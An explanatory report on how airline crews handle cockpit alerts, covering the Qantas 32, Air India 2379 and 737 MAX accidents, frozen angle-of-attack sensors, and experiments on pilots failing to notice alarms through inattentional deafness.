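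De Crespigny flew the aircraft, mostly on autopilot, while the first officer worked through the ECAM messages. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing. The extra pilots calculated whether the aircraft could stop on the runway. When they entered nine failed systems and the maximum permitted landing weight into a laptop program, it gave no result. At that weight, the program added a safety margin for each failed system, and the nine margins together made the required distance longer than the runway. When they entered the true weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, the program applied the margin only once and showed 100 metres to spare. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end.

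The pilots could do all this because the aircraft was controllable and had enough fuel to wait. They kept checking that both were still true and asked for a holding area within 30 nautical miles of the airport.

Even the completed ECAM list showed the crew only what had failed, and they needed to know whether enough still worked for a landing. De Crespigny calls this switch from what has failed to what still works "inverting the logic", and he has proposed a button that would reduce ECAM to the minimum steps for an immediate landing. After completing the list and starting the auxiliary power unit, the crew spent about 27 minutes looking through the system pages to find what still worked. They then tested the controls by hand, and did so again each time they extended the flaps or gear.

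The crew also kept responding to alerts. During the final approach, a low-energy alert sounded at 1,000 feet and another at 362 feet, and de Crespigny added thrust both times. A stall warning sounded when the aircraft was three feet above the runway. De Crespigny argues that the calculated approach speeds were too low and left too little margin above stall speed. Airbus found that all three alerts were genuine but that the aircraft had kept its required margins.

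We know less about how the pilots reached their decisions than about what they did. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours, and it recorded over the emergency because it kept running while the neighbouring engine would not stop. The ATSB had to rely on the crew's memories for that period. QF32.aero's *ATSB Final Report on QF32* points out that the official account covers what the pilots did, but not why or how.

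### Would two pilots have managed?

A crew of two could probably have coped as well, if they had the same amount of time. The captain and first officer did the essential work, and the ATSB found that they had used the other pilots for tasks not essential to the safety of the flight. De Crespigny also thinks the normal division of work between two pilots worked well. Two pilots alone would have had to do the landing calculation, the cabin inspection and most of the announcements themselves, so they would have needed longer in the holding pattern, and they would have had fewer people to question a doubtful message. The simulator sessions after the accident did not test this, as they examined how the aircraft handled and not how pilots dealt with ECAM.

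The Qantas crew also had time, which is harder to replace than the extra pilots. They opened the hydraulic page 11 minutes after the first message and were still deciding whether to believe ECAM. Air France 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected. Its crew had far fewer failures to deal with, but they had to fly the aircraft by hand while working out what was wrong. A crew can work patiently through a list only while someone, or the autopilot, keeps the aircraft under control.

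### Air India 2379

On 4 August 2026, an Air India A320 was cruising at 36,000 feet on its way from Phuket to Delhi, with the seat belt signs off. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau describes the sequence of events in its *Preliminary Report* (2026).

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The flight control system detects the loss of the green hydraulic system |
| 4 | It detects the loss of the blue and yellow systems |
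| 5 | The autopilot disconnects and a continuous chime starts |
| 8 | The stall warning sounds, for two seconds |
| About 9 | The blue system recovers, and the other two follow within seconds |

The aircraft rose 372 feet and then dropped to 292 feet below its assigned height. The upset injured 24 people, four of them seriously.

The preliminary report does not explain how the hydraulic loss led to the stall warning, but the most likely link is the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. The A320 moves them with hydraulic power, and any one of its three hydraulic systems can fail without much loss of control. When all three failed, neither the pilots nor the computers could hold the elevators in position. According to an Airbus analysis described in *Airbus flags hydraulics failure in AI2379 plunge* (Raj, 2026), the elevators and ailerons moved without any command for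 about four seconds. If the elevators drifted in the direction that raises the nose, the angle of attack would have increased, and in cruise a small increase is enough to set off the warning. The computers normally prevent a stall by moving the elevators, which they could not do without hydraulic power.

The initial climb fits this explanation. The Straits Times' *Air India A320 issued stall warning when seatbelt signs off, injuring 24* (2026) also reports a sharp pitch up and then down, which fits too. But investigators have not published the angle of attack, so a false warning remains possible. They also have not established why the system detected a loss of pressure. Airbus asked the airline to check the pressure sensors, switches and wiring, and the hydraulics. The device that lets the green and yellow systems pressurise each other had been out of service for a week, but that would not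 explain the loss of the blue system.

When the stall warning sounded, the co-pilot correctly pushed the sidestick forward, but at first nothing happened. If the stick was still forward when the elevators began to work again, it could have made the drop steeper, but the published timings do not show whether it was.

ECAM could not have helped in the time available. The maintenance record lists its warnings of low hydraulic pressure, autopilot disconnection, elevator faults and low fluid in two reservoirs, as well as messages about two emergency exits. The upset may have caused the exit messages, since investigators found a broken handle on one of the doors. By the time a pilot could have read the first procedure, the hydraulic systems were already recovering.

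## How did one faulty sensor set off conflicting alerts on the 737 MAX?

Most of the messages on Qantas 32 reflected damage spread across the aircraft. In each of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, nearly all the alerts came from one faulty angle-of-attack sensor on the captain's side. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The false readings also caused software called MCAS to lower the nose repeatedly, and the pilots got no alert that it was doing so.

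### A wrong reading that passed the checks

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, explains how the left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft came to read about 21 degrees too high.

The aircraft's previous sensor had become unreliable in cold air. The computers detected its bad signal and replaced the captain's speed and altitude readings with amber flags. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the sensor with a repaired one. The repair shop may have calibrated it with a test instrument in the wrong mode. When investigators reproduced that mistake, it shifted both of the sensor's outputs by the same amount, and the sensor still passed the manufacturer's tests. A check after installation should have revealed the error. The engineer called the result satisfactory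 but had not recorded the values, and the photographs offered as evidence showed a different aircraft.

The replacement angle-of-attack sensor was more dangerous than the one it replaced because its circuits worked. The aircraft's computers check those circuits and reject the reading if they find a fault. They found none, so they passed a plausible but false angle to every system that used it.

### From one reading to many alerts

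One of the sensor's outputs goes to the computer that operates the stick shaker on that side. The other goes to a computer that calculates speed and altitude from air pressure and the angle of attack. Because the measured angle was too high, the captain's displayed speed and altitude were too low. Other computers compared the two pilots' displays and reported that they disagreed.

| Effect of the false reading | What triggers it | Checklist or response |
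|---|---|---|
| Stick shaker on the captain's side | Angle close to a stall | Stall recovery, unless the crew judge it false |
| "IAS DISAGREE" | Speeds differ by over 5 knots for over 5 seconds | Airspeed Unreliable |
| "ALT DISAGREE" | Altitudes differ by over 200 feet for over 5 seconds | Altitude Disagree |
| "FEEL DIFF PRESS" light | A system that makes the control column heavier near a stall runs for over 30 seconds | Feel Differential Pressure |
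| Nose-down trim by MCAS | High angle, with flaps up and autopilot off | No alert; crew must recognise a runaway stabiliser |

The false angle also raised the minimum safe speed on the captain's display. On Lion Air 610, a voice called "airspeed low" while that display showed 306 knots. Eight seconds later, the bands marking speeds that were too low and too high met, leaving no safe speed between them. Just before the crash, the overspeed warning sounded while the stick shaker was still warning of a stall.

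### Why no alert identified the trim

The trim depends on the angle of the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, because the MAX's larger engines tended to raise the nose at high angles of attack. MCAS used only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors on any flight. When that sensor's reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose. On Lion Air 610, the first movement lasted about ten seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

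Boeing expected pilots to treat this as a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the trim moves without a command. The procedure is to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle, cut power to the trim motor with two switches, and turn the trim wheel by hand. There is no light, sound or message for a runaway, so the crew have to recognise it from the turning wheel, the heavy column and the falling nose.

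These signs were ambiguous. An older function called speed trim often turns the same wheel after takeoff, and at the same rate, as KNKT found in simulator sessions. MCAS also stopped whenever a pilot trimmed, whereas Boeing had reasoned about a continuous movement. On earlier 737s, pilots could interrupt automatic nose-down trim by pulling back on the column, but Boeing designed the MAX so that this did not work while MCAS was active. Neither the flight manuals nor the crews' training mentioned MCAS.

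The alerts that did appear led to checklists about instruments. In the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, pilots compare their speed displays once the aircraft is stable and in trim, but MCAS kept putting the aircraft out of trim. Even if the pilots had made the comparison, it might not have been conclusive, because a display counts as unreliable only if it is more than 20 knots from the expected speed, and the two pilots' displays on Lion Air 610 differed by only about 15 knots.

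### Three crews

A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before the crash.

| | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor above right | About 21° | About 21° | About 59° |
| Stick shaker | About 96 minutes, until landing | Nearly the whole flight | Until near the end |
| Other alerts | Speed, altitude, feel pressure | Speed, altitude, feel pressure, "airspeed low" | Speed, altitude, master caution |
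| Checklists | Airspeed Unreliable, Altitude Disagree, Runaway Stabilizer | Airspeed Unreliable, unfinished | Runaway Stabilizer |
| Power to trim motor | Off, briefly on, then off | Left on | Off, then apparently on again |
| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed after about 11 minutes | Crashed after about 6 minutes |

The captain on 28 October knew that the sensor had just been replaced. After comparing the two pilots' displays, the captain decided that the left-hand one was wrong and gave control to the first officer, then confirmed the fault by checking both displays against the standby instrument. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The automatic trim moved three times before the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain then cut power to the trim motor, roughly eight minutes after takeoff. When the captain restored power a few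 minutes later, the problem returned almost at once, and the crew turned it off again. They had found the remedy without knowing the cause, and the captain's report suggested that speed trim had been "running to the wrong direction".

About a minute after Lion Air 610 took off, the captain called for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer didn't do them and took more than three and a half minutes to start reading the checklist. The crew also asked a controller for their altitude, but controllers' screens show the altitude the aircraft transmits, so the crew couldn't use the answer to work out which instrument was right.

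The crew stopped MCAS for about two minutes by extending the flaps, probably without knowing why this helped, and then retracted them. For the next five minutes the captain countered each MCAS movement with enough nose-up trim to keep the aircraft under control, then handed over to the first officer without explaining the need to keep trimming. In the last minute, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about 10. By the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with as much as 103 pounds of force. Certification tests allow no more than 75 pounds, with two hands and only for a short time.

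The Ethiopian captain's display also gave a misleading command to lower the nose. Its flight director bar moved to 10 degrees below the horizon shortly after takeoff, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. This crew did cut power to the trim motor, after MCAS had moved the stabiliser twice. But the captain had not fully restored the trim first, as the NTSB notes, so the crew had to keep pulling back to stay level. They could not trim with the hand wheel. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had switched the power back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later.

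### The missing "AOA DISAGREE" alert

Another message, "AOA DISAGREE", should have appeared when the two angle-of-attack readings differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. Boeing had included it on every new 737 since 2006 and meant to do the same on the MAX. But a supplier's software made the message depend on an optional angle-of-attack display. Only about 20% of airlines had bought that display, and Lion Air was not among them.

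Boeing discovered the error in 2017, within months of the first MAX deliveries. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020. A Boeing review after the Lion Air crash reached the same conclusion, though the company brought the correction forward.

Boeing had a reasonable case as far as the pilots' actions were concerned. The checklist for "AOA DISAGREE" contained no steps, and reading it might have delayed the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Still, the message would have identified the sensor behind the other alerts, and KNKT believes its absence reduced the crew's understanding of their situation. But no procedure linked that sensor to the trim, so a crew who saw the message would have had to make the connection themselves.

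The "AOA DISAGREE" alert would probably have helped the mechanics more. After the flight on 28 October, the captain logged the speed and altitude disagreements and the feel-pressure light, but not the stick shaker or the trim problem. The procedures for the logged faults sent the engineer to the pressure lines and did not require checking the angle-of-attack values. The alert would have led to that check. KNKT thinks the captain would most likely have reported it, in which case mechanics could have found the bad sensor before flight 610.

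### What Boeing's simulator tests left out

Before certification, Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. Its engineers moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, and pilots responded. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots had no stick shaker or messages about speed or altitude.

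Boeing rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would readily recognise the movement and correct it at once. The rating determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and that Boeing had never evaluated how the combined alerts might affect pilots' choice of procedure.

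That conclusion rests on three flights and earlier research on emergencies, not on a test comparing pilots' responses with and without the extra alerts. KNKT's simulator sessions in December 2018 offer some support. Participants found it hard to get through the Airspeed Unreliable checklist with the alerts and radio calls of the accident flight recreated. But they knew what was coming, so the sessions cannot show how a surprised crew would behave.

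The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, numbered A-19-10 to A-19-16. It asked the FAA to require Boeing to reconsider the MAX's safety assessments, taking account of every alert that might accompany a fault, and to change the design, procedures or training where needed (A-19-10). It also asked the FAA to extend this requirement to all other airliner types certified in the United States (A-19-11), to notify foreign regulators (A-19-12), and to develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules (A-19-13 and A-19-14).

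The last two recommendations concern diagnostic tools that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts are active. A-19-15 calls for standards for these tools, and A-19-16 would make them compulsory. Sumwalt (2019), in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, told the US Senate that KNKT had repeated all seven recommendations in its final report. BEA had made a similar recommendation after Air France 447. It was closed in February 2019, with the response rated only "partially adequate". According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops*, a US law has since required newly built MAXs to have an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed alerts before they can be certified.

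### Could the crews have saved both aircraft?

The flight on 28 October shows that a crew could survive the fault. Soon after the Lion Air crash, Fortune (2018) quoted Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, who asked why one crew had coped and the next had not. Pilot and writer James Albright warns on Code7700 that blaming the design can obscure the need for better training. Lion Air's records support part of this argument. Instructors had noted that the first officer had difficulty handling the aircraft and finding the right checklist, and that the captain needed to improve teamwork.

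Following existing procedures could also have kept MCAS from activating. Boeing's training manual told crews with unreliable airspeed to leave the flaps where they were until the aircraft was stable. MCAS could not act with the flaps extended, and pilots in KNKT's simulator who kept them extended and returned to land had no significant trouble. But pilots who had never heard of MCAS could not know that retracting the flaps would allow it to act. The crew on 28 October completed the memorised steps but still retracted the flaps, and MCAS activated.

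Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, drew objections from both the NTSB and BEA. They agreed that MCAS had played a central part but thought the report gave too little weight to the crew's performance. The NTSB pointed to inadequate use of the electric trim and poor control of thrust. High speed increases the load on the stabiliser, which makes the hand wheel harder to turn. BEA criticised the crew's actions and coordination even before MCAS first activated. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also had information that the Lion Air crews had lacked, because in November 2018 the FAA had ordered an addition to the runaway stabiliser procedure that described the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to leave the trim power off.

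These criticisms help to explain why the aircraft crashed, but they don't justify the assumption in Boeing's safety assessment that pilots would respond immediately. Even the successful crew took several minutes, with a third pilot helping. The Ethiopian crew's experience is stronger evidence against the assumption, since they identified the right switches and still could not regain control. The NTSB argues that designers should limit the consequences of human error, and a hazard rating has to hold for weaker crews as well as strong ones.

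### False stall warnings from frozen sensors

False stick-shaker warnings can also occur on older 737s, and the cause can be a frozen angle-of-attack sensor rather than a miscalibrated one. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors* describes a directive that the FAA proposed in August 2026 for 133 737-300s, -400s and -500s on the US register. These aircraft don't have MCAS, and de Vries (2026), in *FAA Proposes a Fix for Frozen Sensors That Trigger False Stall Warnings*, notes that the problem is unrelated to the one on the MAX.

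The proposal followed stick shaker activations on MD-90s, which use related sensors. Water can enter the pivot of the sensor's vane and freeze, which stops the vane turning with the airflow. The false warnings came as the aircraft accelerated to cruising speed at the top of the climb, probably because the vane had stuck at the larger angle of the climb while the stall threshold fell as the aircraft sped up. The FAA calls these "nuisance" activations, although by its own definitions an alert caused by a sensor fault is a false alert.

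Airlines would have to fit heaters to both sensors, at about $2,125 per aircraft, and test them repeatedly. Some aircraft would need further work costing up to $109,883. The FAA took comments until 2 October. It had already proposed similar measures for the MD-90 itself and for the 727, 757 and 767. The FAA is concerned about missed warnings as well as unwanted ones, because a vane frozen at a small angle could stop the stick shaker from activating as the wing approached a real stall.

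## Why do pilots sometimes not hear an alarm that is sounding?

In some accidents, an alarm sounded and the crew showed no sign of hearing it, unlike the 737 MAX crews, who clearly noticed the stick shaker that ran for most of their flights. One possible reason is inattentional deafness, in which a person is too absorbed in a task to notice a sound. Experiments have found it in pilots in simulators and in real aircraft. It is much less certain how often it happens with real airliner alarms, and investigators can rarely distinguish it from other reasons for not responding.

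### Three reasons for not responding

A pilot may hear an alarm and dismiss it, as people often do after many false alarms. The pilot may also mistake it for something else, as the Helios crew did with the cabin pressure horn and the Qantas 32 crew did with the emergency call from the cabin. Or the pilot may never become aware of the sound.

Fewer false alarms make pilots less likely to dismiss a real one, and more distinctive sounds reduce confusion. A pilot who is unaware of the sound needs something that gets their attention while they are focused on something else. An observer can't tell these three cases apart by watching the pilot, so an experiment on inattentional deafness has to rule out dismissal and confusion.

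### Experiments in simulators and in flight

People in aviation have usually blamed unanswered alarms on pilots' decisions, poor hearing or deliberate risk-taking. Dehais and colleagues (2014), in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, tested whether a lack of attention could also be a cause. They had 28 general aviation pilots make two landings in a simulator, with a landing gear alarm sounding during each. All 28 noticed the alarm when nothing else went wrong. When they also had to deal with windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can force an aircraft down near the ground, 11 of them (39.3%) did not report the alarm or react to it appropriately.

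Poor hearing can't explain this result, because the same pilots heard the alarm on the calmer landing. But a pilot fighting windshear might hear a gear alarm, decide it can wait, and then forget it. The sample is also small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%. *The unnoticed zoo* (Utz, Knauss and Carbon, 2022) describes an earlier experiment of this kind in which eight of 14 pilots missed the alarm. The alarm required them to abandon the landing, but seven of those eight did not.

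A surprise alarm gives researchers only one good measurement per pilot, because the pilot is on guard afterwards. Most later experiments therefore use an "oddball" task, in which short sounds play every few seconds while the participant flies or directs air traffic. About four in five are ordinary sounds that the participant should ignore. The rest represent alarms, and the participant presses a button on hearing one.

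Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues (2015), in *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, gave this task to 15 students, who also had to judge from a simplified cockpit display whether an aircraft could land. The students missed 3.0% of the alarm tones when they could ignore the landing task, 21.7% during easy landing judgements and 31.9% during hard ones. False reports stayed at 3 to 4%, so the students had not simply become more reluctant to press the button, which would have made false reports rarer too.

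Experienced pilots miss alarms as well. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, Dehais, Raphaëlle Roy and Sébastien Scannella put 13 pilots in a simulator that moves like an aircraft. In the hard scenario, which Dehais describes in The Conversation's *Why pilots don't always hear alarms*, smoke filled the cockpit and the pilots had to make an emergency landing. They missed 57.7% of the alarms.

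Callan, Gateau and colleagues (2018) repeated the task in real flights in *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*. Thirteen pilots and student pilots flew a light aircraft for about an hour while an instructor simulated engine failures and sent them to a grass airstrip that was hard to see. The alarm was a short chirp in the headset, loud enough to hear over the engine at full power. On average the pilots missed 38% of about 180 alarms, with individual rates ranging from 16% to 65%. They missed more alarms when the aircraft was descending or banking more steeply. Overload may explain this, but the response button was on the control stick, so hard manoeuvring may also have made it awkward to press. Ten volunteers in another set of real flights missed 36% of alarms, according to *A pBCI to Predict Attentional Error Before it Happens*.

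### What the brain does with a missed alarm

Researchers also record brain activity, because they cannot tell from a missing button press why a person failed to respond. In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltage changes after each sound. One of these, the N100, occurs about a tenth of a second after the sound and reflects early analysis in the brain's hearing areas. Another, the P300, appears roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds after the sound if the person recognises it as one that matters.

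Fabre, Peysakhovich and Causse (2016), in *Measuring the Amplitude of the N100 Component*, looked for the early response in 16 private pilots who flew an A320 simulator while hearing tones they did not have to respond to. In *The effects of visual working memory load on detection and neural processing*, people had to detect sounds while holding visual information in memory. The results agree better on the late response than on the early one.

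| Study | Comparison | Early response | Late response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giraudet and colleagues | Hard and easy landing judgements | No change | Smaller when hard |
| *The effects of visual working memory load* | High and low memory load | No change | Smaller when high |
| Fabre and colleagues | Hard and easy simulated flights | Smaller when hard | Not reported |
| Dehais, Roy and Scannella | Missed and heard alarms, simulator | Smaller when missed | Smaller when missed |
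| Callan and colleagues | Missed and heard alarms, real flight | Smaller when missed | No clear difference |

A weak late response is evidence against dismissal, because someone who recognised an alarm and chose to ignore it should normally still show a strong one. But the students in Giraudet and colleagues' experiment might have mistaken alarm tones for ordinary ones, which would also produce the normal early response and weak late response found there. The ordinary and alarm tones were 1,900 and 1,950 hertz, less than half a semitone apart. The students could tell them apart almost perfectly when they had nothing else to do, but distinguishing such similar sounds may itself take attention.

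In *Busy and confused?*, 60 participants listened for a target tone among one, two or three different tones. With no other task, they missed 0.53% of targets when there was one tone, 1.11% with two and 24.44% with three. Since they had nothing else to do, they probably missed most of the targets in the three-tone condition because they confused the tones. When the participants also had a demanding aviation task, they missed 68.64%.

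A weak early response, the N100, is better evidence of deafness because it means that the brain processed the sound less from the start. But attention normally strengthens the N100, so a weak one could mean that the brain suppressed the sound, or only that attention did not strengthen the response.

### Three possible mechanisms

The simplest explanation is that sight, hearing and thought share one limited supply of attention. If so, a harder main task should cause people to miss more alarms, whichever sense the alarms use. Giraudet and colleagues' students also missed more visual alarms during hard judgements (25%) than during easy ones (12%). *Load-induced inattentional deafness* (Raveh and Lavie, 2014) reports four experiments in which people detected tones less well during a harder visual search. The effect remained when participants reported the tone before answering the visual question,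 so they had not merely forgotten it. It also remained when a tone played on half the trials, so tones did not have to be unexpected to be missed.

Brain scans also support this explanation. Durantin and colleagues (2017), in *Neural signature of inattentional deafness*, had people fly a simulated air race inside a scanner while listening for alarms. Two areas at the front of the brain were more active when participants missed an alarm than when they heard one, and the same areas were active when they missed a gate on the course. We would expect this if flying and listening compete for the same limited mental capacity.

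Shared attention also suggests that people with greater mental capacity should miss fewer alarms, but the evidence is mixed. Kreitz (2015), in *Does working memory capacity predict cross modally induced failures of awareness*, found no such link, and neither did Dehais, Roy and Scannella. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making*, tested 84 students and found that how much they could store in memory made no difference to how well they detected alarms. Students who were better at keeping track of two changing streams of information did detect alarms better (a correlation of 0.63). But one stream was visual and the other spoken, so this test closely resembled the alarm task.

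Another explanation is visual dominance, the tendency for sight to override hearing when the two compete. If this is right, people with a stronger tendency should miss more alarms. Dehais, Roy and Scannella measured the tendency before the flights, and it was the only trait they tested that predicted misses. With 13 pilots and several traits, one such link could easily arise by chance. Visual dominance also cannot explain why students missed more visual alarms as well as audible ones.

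A third possibility is that the brain suppresses sounds early, before the person could become aware of them. The experiments that found a weaker N100 favour this, as does a University College London study in which a demanding visual task weakened the brain's early response to sounds. Maria Chait, one of its researchers, told Neuroscience News (*Focusing on Visual Tasks Makes Us Deaf to Our Surroundings*) that participants "were not actually hearing them in the first place". *Auditory Figure-Ground Segregation Is Impaired by High Visual Load* reports that a demanding visual task also weakened the brain's response to patterns in sounds unrelated to the task. But *Cortical responses to changes in acoustic regularity* found that a harder visual task had no effect on the brain's response to changes in unattended sound.

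The pilots in the motion simulator and in real flight were listening for alarms, yet their early response was still weaker when they missed one. This conflicts with the view of Fabre and colleagues that the early response weakens only when people are not listening for the sound, although that view would explain why Giraudet and colleagues found no change. Timing may matter more, since the sound and the visual task began at the same moment in the London study but not in the memory experiment.

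The published result is more modest than Dehais's statement in The Conversation that the front of the brain "effectively switched off the auditory cortex" during the simulated air race. Durantin and colleagues found a weaker connection between one of the frontal areas and the hearing areas. Callan and colleagues, who include Dehais, note that the hearing areas themselves were no less active, but add that the scanner may have been too slow to catch a brief change.

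Shared attention and early suppression are compatible explanations, since a shortage of attention could trigger the suppression. The evidence is strongest for some shared limit. It is still unclear whether the brain also actively blocks the sound.

### Too much to see or too much to work out?

Psychologists distinguish perceptual load, which is how much a person has to see or hear and tell apart, from cognitive load, which is how much they have to remember and work out. A simpler cockpit display reduces perceptual load but may leave the pilot with just as much to work out.

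An influential experiment by Macdonald and Lavie suggested that perceptual load can make people miss sounds. As Utz and colleagues summarise it, 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy visual task, but only seven did during a hard one. Murphy and colleagues then found no effect of perceptual load in four experiments, but their main tasks used sound rather than vision. Their work therefore did not directly repeat the earlier experiment, and it remains unclear whether crowded displays make people miss sounds.

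In *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016) compared the effects of cognitive and perceptual load in a simplified air traffic control task. Twenty students missed 28.76% of alarms while guiding one aircraft and 46.21% while guiding two. Adding more aircraft around the edge of the screen did not change how many alarms they missed.

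Neither result is conclusive. The second aircraft always arrived halfway through a session, so tiredness could have contributed to the extra misses. The added aircraft at the edge barely affected performance on the visual tasks, so they may not have increased perceptual load enough to test the theory. The students' pupils were also smaller just before alarms they missed. Pupils usually widen during heavy mental work, so some of these misses may have come from lapses of concentration rather than overload.

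### Why the miss rates are not estimates for airliners

Miss rates of 30 to 60% arise partly because researchers need many misses to compare with hits, so they make the tasks harder until people miss enough alarms. In an earlier version of the air traffic task, people missed only about 6% of alarms in the harder condition, so Causse and colleagues made the task more demanding. Callan and colleagues excluded five participants because of equipment failures, poor brain recordings or too few misses, and these exclusions may have raised the average miss rate.

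Participants also had reasons to give the alarms lower priority. In the air traffic task, they lost points for mistakes with the aircraft but not for missing a tone. Durantin and colleagues told their participants to concentrate on flying. Some missed alarms may therefore reflect participants' priorities more than deafness.

A real cockpit alarm should be harder to miss than a tone lasting a tenth of a second, because it is usually louder and longer, has a meaning, and often comes with a light. But the participants knew that alarms were coming and heard one about every 20 seconds, while an airline pilot may go years without hearing a particular warning in flight. The windshear experiment is the most realistic in this respect because it used a single alarm in a situation where the alarm mattered.

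### Can deafness explain real accidents?

Fabre and colleagues attribute the crash of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 in Florida in 1972 to inattentional deafness. The pilots were preoccupied with a burnt-out landing gear light and did not react to an alarm. They also cite First Air flight 6560. This explanation is plausible in both cases, but a cockpit recording can show only that an alarm sounded and nobody mentioned it, which would also be true if a pilot heard the alarm and dismissed it. Mumaw's count of undetected alerts cannot separate unheard alerts from dismissed ones either, and it includes some alerts that made no sound.

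Sometimes there is better evidence of whether a pilot heard an alarm. A pilot who comments on an alarm has heard it, and one who cancels it has at least noticed a sound. But Giraudet and colleagues point out that many pilots' first reaction to a loud alarm is to silence it, so cancelling does not prove that the pilot understood it. Investigators can also ask survivors, but their memories can be unreliable. After their flights, the pilots in Callan and colleagues' study estimated how many alarms they had detected. They were wrong by 13 percentage points on average, and one was wrong by 41.

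The experiments also tested one pilot at a time, but airliners have at least two. If each pilot independently had a 39% chance of missing an alarm, both would miss it about 15% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because a serious problem tends to absorb both pilots.

Another difference is that Air France 447's stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and no experiment on pilots has tested an alarm of comparable length. But people can miss long sounds. Utz and colleagues describe an experiment in which a man's voice repeated "I'm a gorilla" for 19 seconds while participants followed other people's conversations. Of those listening to two women talking, 70% did not notice the man's voice.

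Inattentional deafness is a credible explanation for some unanswered alarms, but investigators can rarely establish it in a particular case. Its main practical value is that they need not assume a crew that didn't respond was careless or chose to take a risk.

### Making alarms harder to miss

Some of the most direct evidence concerns training. Of the 11 pilots who missed the alarm in the windshear experiment, eight met windshear on their first landing, and only three had made the calm landing first, when they heard the alarm without distraction. Dehais and colleagues recommend training built around particular cases. Repetition alone may not be enough, since Giraudet and colleagues' students missed nearly as many tones at the end of 400 trials as at the beginning.

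Designers can also make an alarm sound rougher. Rough sounds vary rapidly in loudness, for instance 60 times a second, which makes them harsh, like a scream. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) found that they reduced inattentional deafness under high mental workload. The benefit may depend on what a rough alarm replaces, because sirens and fire alarms already use roughness, as *Rough is salient* notes. In *Salient sounds distort time perception and production*, people tapping in time with clicks were no more distracted by very rough sounds than by slightly rough ones. *Acoustic estimation of voice roughness* finds that most evidence links roughness with attention, but that some of the effects are small.

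Fabre and colleagues favour speech, such as a voice announcing "autopilot disengaged" instead of a tone. They cite a simulator experiment in which spoken words received more processing than simple tones. A spoken alert also says what is wrong, which should reduce confusion. But the gorilla experiment shows that people can miss a voice while listening to other voices, and pilots spend much of a busy approach listening to the radio and each other. *Effects of Acoustic Design Parameters of Aural Alerts on Reaction Time* tested tones, voices and combinations of the two on 30 participants, but it measured how fast they reacted, not how many alerts they missed under a heavy workload.

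An alert that pilots feel as vibration should get through where a sound does not if sight suppresses hearing in particular, but pilots could miss it too if the senses share a limited supply of attention. Aircraft already use one such alert, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column. At Amsterdam, the first officer began adding thrust almost as soon as the stick shaker started, although the crew had overlooked a series of visual signs. The stick shaker also makes noise, however, so such cases can't isolate the effect of touch. The same is true of a laboratory emergency task in which 22 people performed best with an alarm that combined light, sound and vibration.

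Another idea is to briefly blank the display that is absorbing the pilot, to free attention for the alarm. This follows from the theory of shared attention, but in windshear the pilot may be using that display to keep the aircraft flying. *Windows into the mind* (Hamann, 2026) discusses a gentler version, in which an assistance system would monitor the pilot's state and highlight important displays that the pilot has missed. This is only a proposal, and its effect on missed alarms is unknown.

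In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues tried to improve the listener instead. They passed a weak current through the scalp over the right front part of the brain while participants did memory training. The combination improved participants' memory control and their sensitivity to alarms under high load. None of them were trained pilots, and their flying task was to decide repeatedly whether to land, based on a picture of a cockpit display. The result supports the idea that mental control affects who hears an alarm, but it falls far short of justifying brain stimulation for airline crews.

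EEG could also help a computer detect when a pilot has missed an alarm and repeat it in another form. Dehais, Roy and Scannella's method classified alarms as missed or heard with 72.2% accuracy. In *Classification of Electrophysiological Signatures With Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Massé, Bartheye and Fabre (2022) reached 76.4% when they trained their software on all participants together. When they trained it separately for each person, accuracy for the best individual was 90.5%. The electrodes are becoming easier to wear, and *Benchmarking cEEGrid and Solid Gel-Based Electrodes to Classify Inattentional Deafness* tested a set that fits around the ear.

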